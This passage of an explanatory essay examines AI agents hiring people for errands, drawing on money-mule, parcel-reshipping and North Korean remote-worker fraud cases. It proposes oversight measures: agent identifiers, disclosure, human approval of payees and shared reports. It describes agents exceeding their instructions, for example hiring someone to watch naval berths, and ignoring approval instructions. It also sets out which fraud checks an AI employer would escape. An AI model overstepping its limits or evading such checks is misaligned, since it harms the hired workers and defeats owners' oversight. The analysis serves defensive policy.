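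The 2023 operation appears to be the latest in the series with published results. CEPOL's *EMPACT 2025 Results*, a summary of joint European policing, does not name a mule operation. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a larger, more recent operation in 97 countries, but that operation targeted scams in general.

Investigators can start from the money instead of the mule. Spanish police broke up a group that used 67 mules, at least 800 bank accounts and 120 business accounts. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reports that the investigation began when police noticed signs of laundering in 19 connected companies. In Romania, investigators broke up a group that had recruited hundreds of mules to launder the proceeds of fake business emails, according to Eurojust (2025).

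An AI agent that paid workers from its owner's account would face the same monitoring, but its payments would look much less suspicious. Monitoring works against mules largely because the money they move has been stolen. The agent's money would belong to the firm, so nobody would report it stolen, and businesses pay contractors small sums all the time.

An AI without access to an owner's account would first have to get past identity verification. Investigators in the 2023 operation reported that criminals were using AI to create false identities and open accounts online. They also found criminals posing as bank officials and visiting elderly people at home to copy their documents and signatures. People ran these frauds, but the false identities suggest that the legal requirement to be a person is a weaker barrier in practice than on paper.

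### Parcel mules

Many American shops stopped sending goods to countries they considered high-risk, so criminals who bought goods with stolen cards began recruiting people inside the United States to receive the parcels and forward them. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) analyses records from seven websites that organised this work between 2010 and 2015. The FBI and postal investigators helped with the research.

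The operator of such a site advertised a job handling packages at home. Other criminals then paid the operator to use the recruits. They bought goods with stolen cards, had the shop send them to a recruit's address, and supplied a prepaid label for forwarding them. The recruit opened the parcel, photographed the contents, repacked it and posted it, usually to Russia. The largest site handled 5,996 packages in nine months, using 881 recruits and the cards of 4,208 people.

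Applicants had to upload copies of documents such as passports and driving licences. The operator could therefore verify exactly who the recruits were, but they knew the operator only through a professional-looking website. If a recruit kept a parcel, the operator could give those documents to the criminals who had paid for it.

Recruits lasted about 30 days. One site promised $2,500 a month. A recruit there asked about the first pay cheque on day 2 and again on day 30, and was told it would arrive by the end of Monday. On day 35 the operator said to send off all the remaining packages first, and when the recruit asked again on day 36, there was no reply. Hao and colleagues found no message showing that any recruit had been paid. The cover story therefore had to last only until payday, and the operator could end all contact by deleting the recruit's account on the site.

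Checks on who had paid for the postage had the clearest effect. When delivery companies began examining the cards used to buy labels, they stopped shipments and discovered recruits. Post office clerks also asked people where their labels had come from, and some recruits became suspicious. The operators responded by banning their customers from buying postage with stolen cards and threatening them with fines of up to $1,000.

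Hao and colleagues suggest three more places to cut the chain:

- A delivery company could look at who follows a parcel online. If a shop sends something to California and only people in Russia check its progress, the parcel deserves a closer look.
- It could look for one account that buys labels for many different senders, especially if all their parcels go to the same place.
- It could inspect more parcels bound for the usual destinations. On the three sites with label records, at least 85% went to Moscow or its surroundings.

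The checks were not tested on ordinary post, so nobody knows how many innocent parcels they would have delayed. The destinations have probably changed because UPS and FedEx suspended deliveries to Russia in 2022.

The estimate that reshipping brought in $1.8 billion a year is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how many cardholders' names appeared at both of two sites. Over seven months, one site used the cards of 761 people and the other those of 3,569, and three names appeared at both. If the sites drew at random from the same pool of victims, that pool contained 761 × 3,569 ÷ 3, or about 905,000 people. Scaling this up to a year and multiplying by an average loss of $1,157 gives $1.8 billion. Two shared names would have given $2.7 billion, and four would have given $1.3 billion. A count as small as three is compatible with anything from about $0.6 billion to almost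 $9 billion.

There seems to be no later study as detailed, but the method has not disappeared. In 2023 the European investigators described criminals who gave young people gift cards or similar means of payment, had them buy goods, and resold the goods online. Munis (2026) writes in *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they’re costing Americans millions* that nearly 50,000 people reported job scams to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, in three years. That total covers every kind of false job, so we cannot tell from it how many people were forwarding parcels.

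An AI agent using its owner's card would pass a check for stolen cards. It might still attract attention if it bought shipping labels for many strangers who all posted parcels to one address, because that pattern does not depend on the card being stolen. A single parcel of supposed massage pillows would not create that pattern.

### Remote workers and the people who host their laptops

North Korea has sent thousands of skilled computer workers abroad to get remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed identities. American employers normally mail each new employee a laptop, which has to connect from the United States. Christina Chapman received such laptops at her home in Arizona and kept them running while North Koreans did the work from elsewhere, using the stolen identities of 68 Americans.

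The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies. Gerut (2025) puts their pay at $17.1 million, an average of about $55,000 per company. Chapman also received wages in her own bank accounts, forged payroll cheques and sent 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In October 2023 investigators searched her home and seized more than 90 laptops, which she had kept with notes on the employer and identity linked to each. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

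Chapman said she had helped the North Koreans unwittingly. She could hardly have believed that the workers were who they claimed to be, since she had forged cheques in other people's names. But none of the crimes she admitted required her to know which country the workers came from. She may have known full well that she was taking part in a fraud but been mistaken about who was behind it.

The IRS does not explain how investigators first noticed the scheme, so it is unclear from this case which check worked. According to WYSU (2025), the workers also tried and failed to get jobs at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. They may have failed because government agencies usually vet staff more strictly than companies do.

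Delivery addresses are one thing to check. Each company saw a single laptop going to a house in Arizona, and only someone who could compare the companies' records would have seen that dozens were going there. But a single employer can still ask why a new recruit wants a computer sent to an address that does not match their documents.

Checking the device's location is less useful, because the purpose of hosting a laptop is to keep it in the right country. Employers have had more success monitoring how the laptop is used. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Amazon had caught an impostor who was controlling a laptop in the United States from abroad. One clue was that keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's offices, when those of a worker in the United States would take only tens of milliseconds. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed in 2024 that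 it had hired a North Korean who passed a background check and four video interviews. Its security software sent an alert when the new laptop began loading malicious software.

Interviews work better when the employer has something to compare the applicant with. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026), an editor at the American news organisation The Markup, describes receiving more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Many gave the same telephone number or email address as other applications, and some gave home addresses in areas with no housing. One applicant claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

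Another applicant used a real person's work history. Losowsky knew somebody at one of the former employers, who confirmed that the man had worked there and recommended him highly. On a video call, however, the applicant said it was freezing in his home town in North Carolina, where the temperature was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky sent a screenshot to the person who had given the reference, who replied that this was a different man. Nobody established whether the applicant had any connection with North Korea.

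Good work does not prove identity either. The Week's *Fake AI job seekers are flooding US companies* quotes an expert who has met employers sorry to lose impostors because they did the job so well.

### Which checks would an AI employer face?

These checks examine different things, and an AI agent that hires people would avoid several of them because it would be the employer rather than the applicant.

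| Check | What it examines | Would an AI that hires people face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification at a bank | The account holder | Yes, unless it uses its owner's account |
| Transaction monitoring | The payer and the flow of money | Yes, but ordinary wages raise few alarms |
| Pattern of label purchases | The payer | Yes, if it sends many parcels |
| Destination of a parcel | The task | Yes, if it sends parcels |
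| Delivery address and device use | The worker | No |
| Live interview | The worker | Only if applicants ask to meet the employer |
| Photograph or finished work | The result | No, because the AI would be asking for it |
| Call to the employer's published number | The employer | Yes, if an applicant makes the call |

The last check is the only one that directly tests whether the employer is real, and applicants have to do it themselves. Fortune (2024) notes that job sites cannot verify every advertisement. It describes a job seeker who began checking recruiters' email addresses and phoning companies after encountering scammers, which she said added a lot of time to her search. Someone applying for a $10 errand is unlikely to spend that time.

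A genuine job advertisement does not prove that the person contacting an applicant works for the employer. Scammers copied The Markup's logo, sent job seekers a fake technical test with a link to the real advertisement, offered them a contract signed by an invented chief executive, and only then asked for bank details. Even if a job site had verified The Markup perfectly, its users would still have been dealing with the scammers.

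### Why rare abuse is hard to screen

Suppose a job platform has 100,000 postings, of which 100 are part of a harmful scheme. A screening rule that catches 80% of the bad postings and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would find 80 bad postings, miss 20, and flag 999 good ones. A moderator would then have 1,079 flagged postings to review, of which about 7% are bad. At five minutes each, that would take about 90 hours, or more than an hour for every bad posting found.

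The share of alarms that are real is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of postings that are bad, s is the share of bad postings that the rule catches, and f is the share of good postings that it wrongly flags. When b is very small, most alarms are false. Catching all 100 bad postings would raise the share of real alarms only from 7% to 9%, while cutting the share of good postings wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 7% to 44%.

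This is also why the seven screening rules for RentAHuman looked so precise, since at least a tenth of the postings in that sample were abusive. In a sample like that, about nine in ten of the postings flagged by the rule in this example would be abusive. Catching 80% is optimistic for errands that look harmless, because their wording may contain nothing a rule can detect.

Grouping the postings by who paid for them helps far more than improving the rule. Suppose every account places 20 postings, five accounts place all 100 bad ones, and the platform reviews only accounts with at least three flags. A bad account will have about 16 flags. An honest account has a 0.1% chance of reaching three, so about five of the 4,995 honest accounts will. The moderator then examines about ten accounts, about half of them bad, instead of 1,079 postings.

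The example assumes that mistaken flags occur at random, but an honest firm whose normal business looks odd, such as one that photographs bank branches for insurers, would trigger the rule repeatedly. It also assumes that a sponsor keeps one account. A sponsor that opened a new account for every errand would never collect three flags on any one of them, so the method depends on knowing when two accounts belong to the same person.

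### Should every agent have an accountable owner?

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, so that people dealing with it could look up information about it and investigators could find out whom to contact after an incident.

For hiring, the system could work like a letter of authority. A firm proves its identity once, to a bank or another trusted company. That company then issues the firm's agent a digitally signed credential, which might state that the agent acts for customer 4471, may spend up to $200 and has permission that expires on Friday. The job platform checks the signature before it accepts a posting. Neither the platform nor the worker needs to know the firm's name, but a court could order the issuer to reveal it.

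An identifier would help most when an agent had exceeded its instructions. If the shipping-data firm's agent hired Marta to watch the naval berths, her complaint would reach a firm that had the logs and could stop the agent. The same would be true of a hijacked agent, although the firm would itself be a victim. An identifier would do much less against Viktor, because Northquay could register its own agent. Criminals could also use stolen identities, as the North Koreans did. Someone asked to photograph a gate could learn from the identifier who was accountable for the agent, but not what the photograph was for.

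A platform would also have to require credentials from people, because software can post through a website meant for them. If only declared agents needed credentials, an agent could avoid the rule by not declaring itself.

Payment companies acted first. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let shops recognise an AI agent and confirm that a cardholder has authorised it. They designed these systems for shopping, but a job platform that takes card payments could use the same information. No general law in the European Union or the United States appears to require AI agents to carry identifiers.

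Existing laws on online marketplaces mostly require them to identify the seller rather than the buyer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, identification and payment details before the trader can sell to consumers there, though it exempts small companies. The American INFORM Consumers Act has similar rules for high-volume sellers of goods. On a gig platform the worker is the seller, so similar rules would identify Marta and might leave Northquay anonymous.

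A fair objection to identifiers is that they would let companies record everything a person's agent does, including requests about health or politics. An issuer could reduce this risk by giving the agent a different number on each platform, but then two platforms could not tell that they had the same customer, which an investigator might need to know. A compromise is to let only the issuer connect the numbers, and only in response to a legal order. This protects ordinary users fairly well but slows investigations.

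Cost is a more serious problem for small platforms and for people without standard documents. Charging several dollars to verify a customer makes little sense for a $10 errand. A platform could rely on a check the customer's bank has already done, or require one only after a customer had hired several people. The second option would leave the first few errands unprotected, and those would also be the hardest to recognise as part of a pattern.

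### Telling workers that the employer is an AI

The law is further along on disclosure than on identifiers. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which companies must design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule seems to cover an agent that interviews applicants or answers their messages. It is less clear whether a job advertisement counts as dealing directly with anyone.

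A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them in a sale or an election. Hiring somebody for an errand could count as buying a service, but legislators wrote the law with customers and voters in mind.

Labelling has been poor in practice. Nearly all the RentAHuman postings in the February 2026 sample were labelled as coming from a human, whether or not one had posted them. Instead of asking posters to describe themselves, the site could have shown workers its own record of how each posting was submitted. This would have corrected many misleading labels without burdening anyone, although it would have missed agents that posted through the website and sometimes labelled a person's script as software.

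A label saying that the employer is an AI may deter hardly anyone on a site that advertises work for AI agents. Larissa Schiavo knew that AI agents had invited her to run their event, and went partly for that reason. If workers preferred human employers, the label could put honest agents at a disadvantage and reward those that lied. The better argument for requiring disclosure is that a false label would break the platform's rules, so the platform could suspend the account without having to prove that the errand was harmful.

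### Asking a person before the agent hires

An agent's owner can also require a person to approve each new worker. This addresses the two cases in which the owner never wanted to hire anyone. At the shipping-data firm, for example, a manager would see the request for an observer above the naval berths before Marta did. Approval offers no protection when the owner has a bad purpose.

The restriction has to be built into the payment account, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction to ask first, but it cannot spend money that the bank will not release. Andon Labs did something similar at the San Francisco shop by having its staff approve large purchases. But a limit based on the amount would miss most errands, because they cost so little. Requiring approval for every new payee, whatever the amount, would suit this risk better.

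The usual objection to having a person approve each request is that people stop reading requests when they get too many. If an agent hires 40 people a day and each request takes a minute to consider properly, its owner would have to spend 40 minutes a day on them, and will probably start clicking "approve" without reading after the first ten. The owner could instead approve a whole project, with a list of its tasks, places and payments. This takes less time and also shows how the tasks fit together. An owner won't question a single request to phone a library, but may well question a list that includes the library, its guards' working hours and a photograph of the back door.

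Approval also creates a record of who knew what, which would make it harder for an owner to claim ignorance later. Some firms may see that as a reason not to ask for approval.

### Sharing reports between platforms

Banks have the most experience sharing information about suspicious customers. American law lets them exchange information about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so if they follow the rules. In 2024 Singapore's central bank opened COSMIC, a platform where six large banks can share details of customers who show several warning signs. Job platforms do not seem to have an equivalent on this scale, although someone banned from one site can often open an account on another. Tip lines collect reports from individuals, but they cannot show that five workers on five sites received money from the same card.

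Platforms could often find a match by sharing only a payment account, a telephone number and the text of a posting. They could scramble these details first, but this protects telephone numbers poorly because a computer can scramble all of the roughly ten billion ten-digit numbers and see which one matches. A neutral organisation that compares the lists and returns only the matches would be safer, though somebody would have to fund and supervise it.

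In the screening example, if the platform shared all 1,079 alarms, every other site would receive warnings about 999 honest postings. A cleaner who had worded an advertisement oddly might become unable to hire or work anywhere, without learning why. Platforms could share only cases that a person had reviewed, delete them after a fixed period, and let people see and challenge what others had said about them. These safeguards would also slow the system down, so warnings might come too late when a disposable agent's job lasts only one evening.

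Sponsors can also move to platforms that share no information, as Russia's recruiters have done on Telegram. Reshipping gives some idea of what such a move costs. Card thieves turned to it when shops stopped sending goods abroad, and the operator of one reshipping site took up to half the value of what they had stolen.
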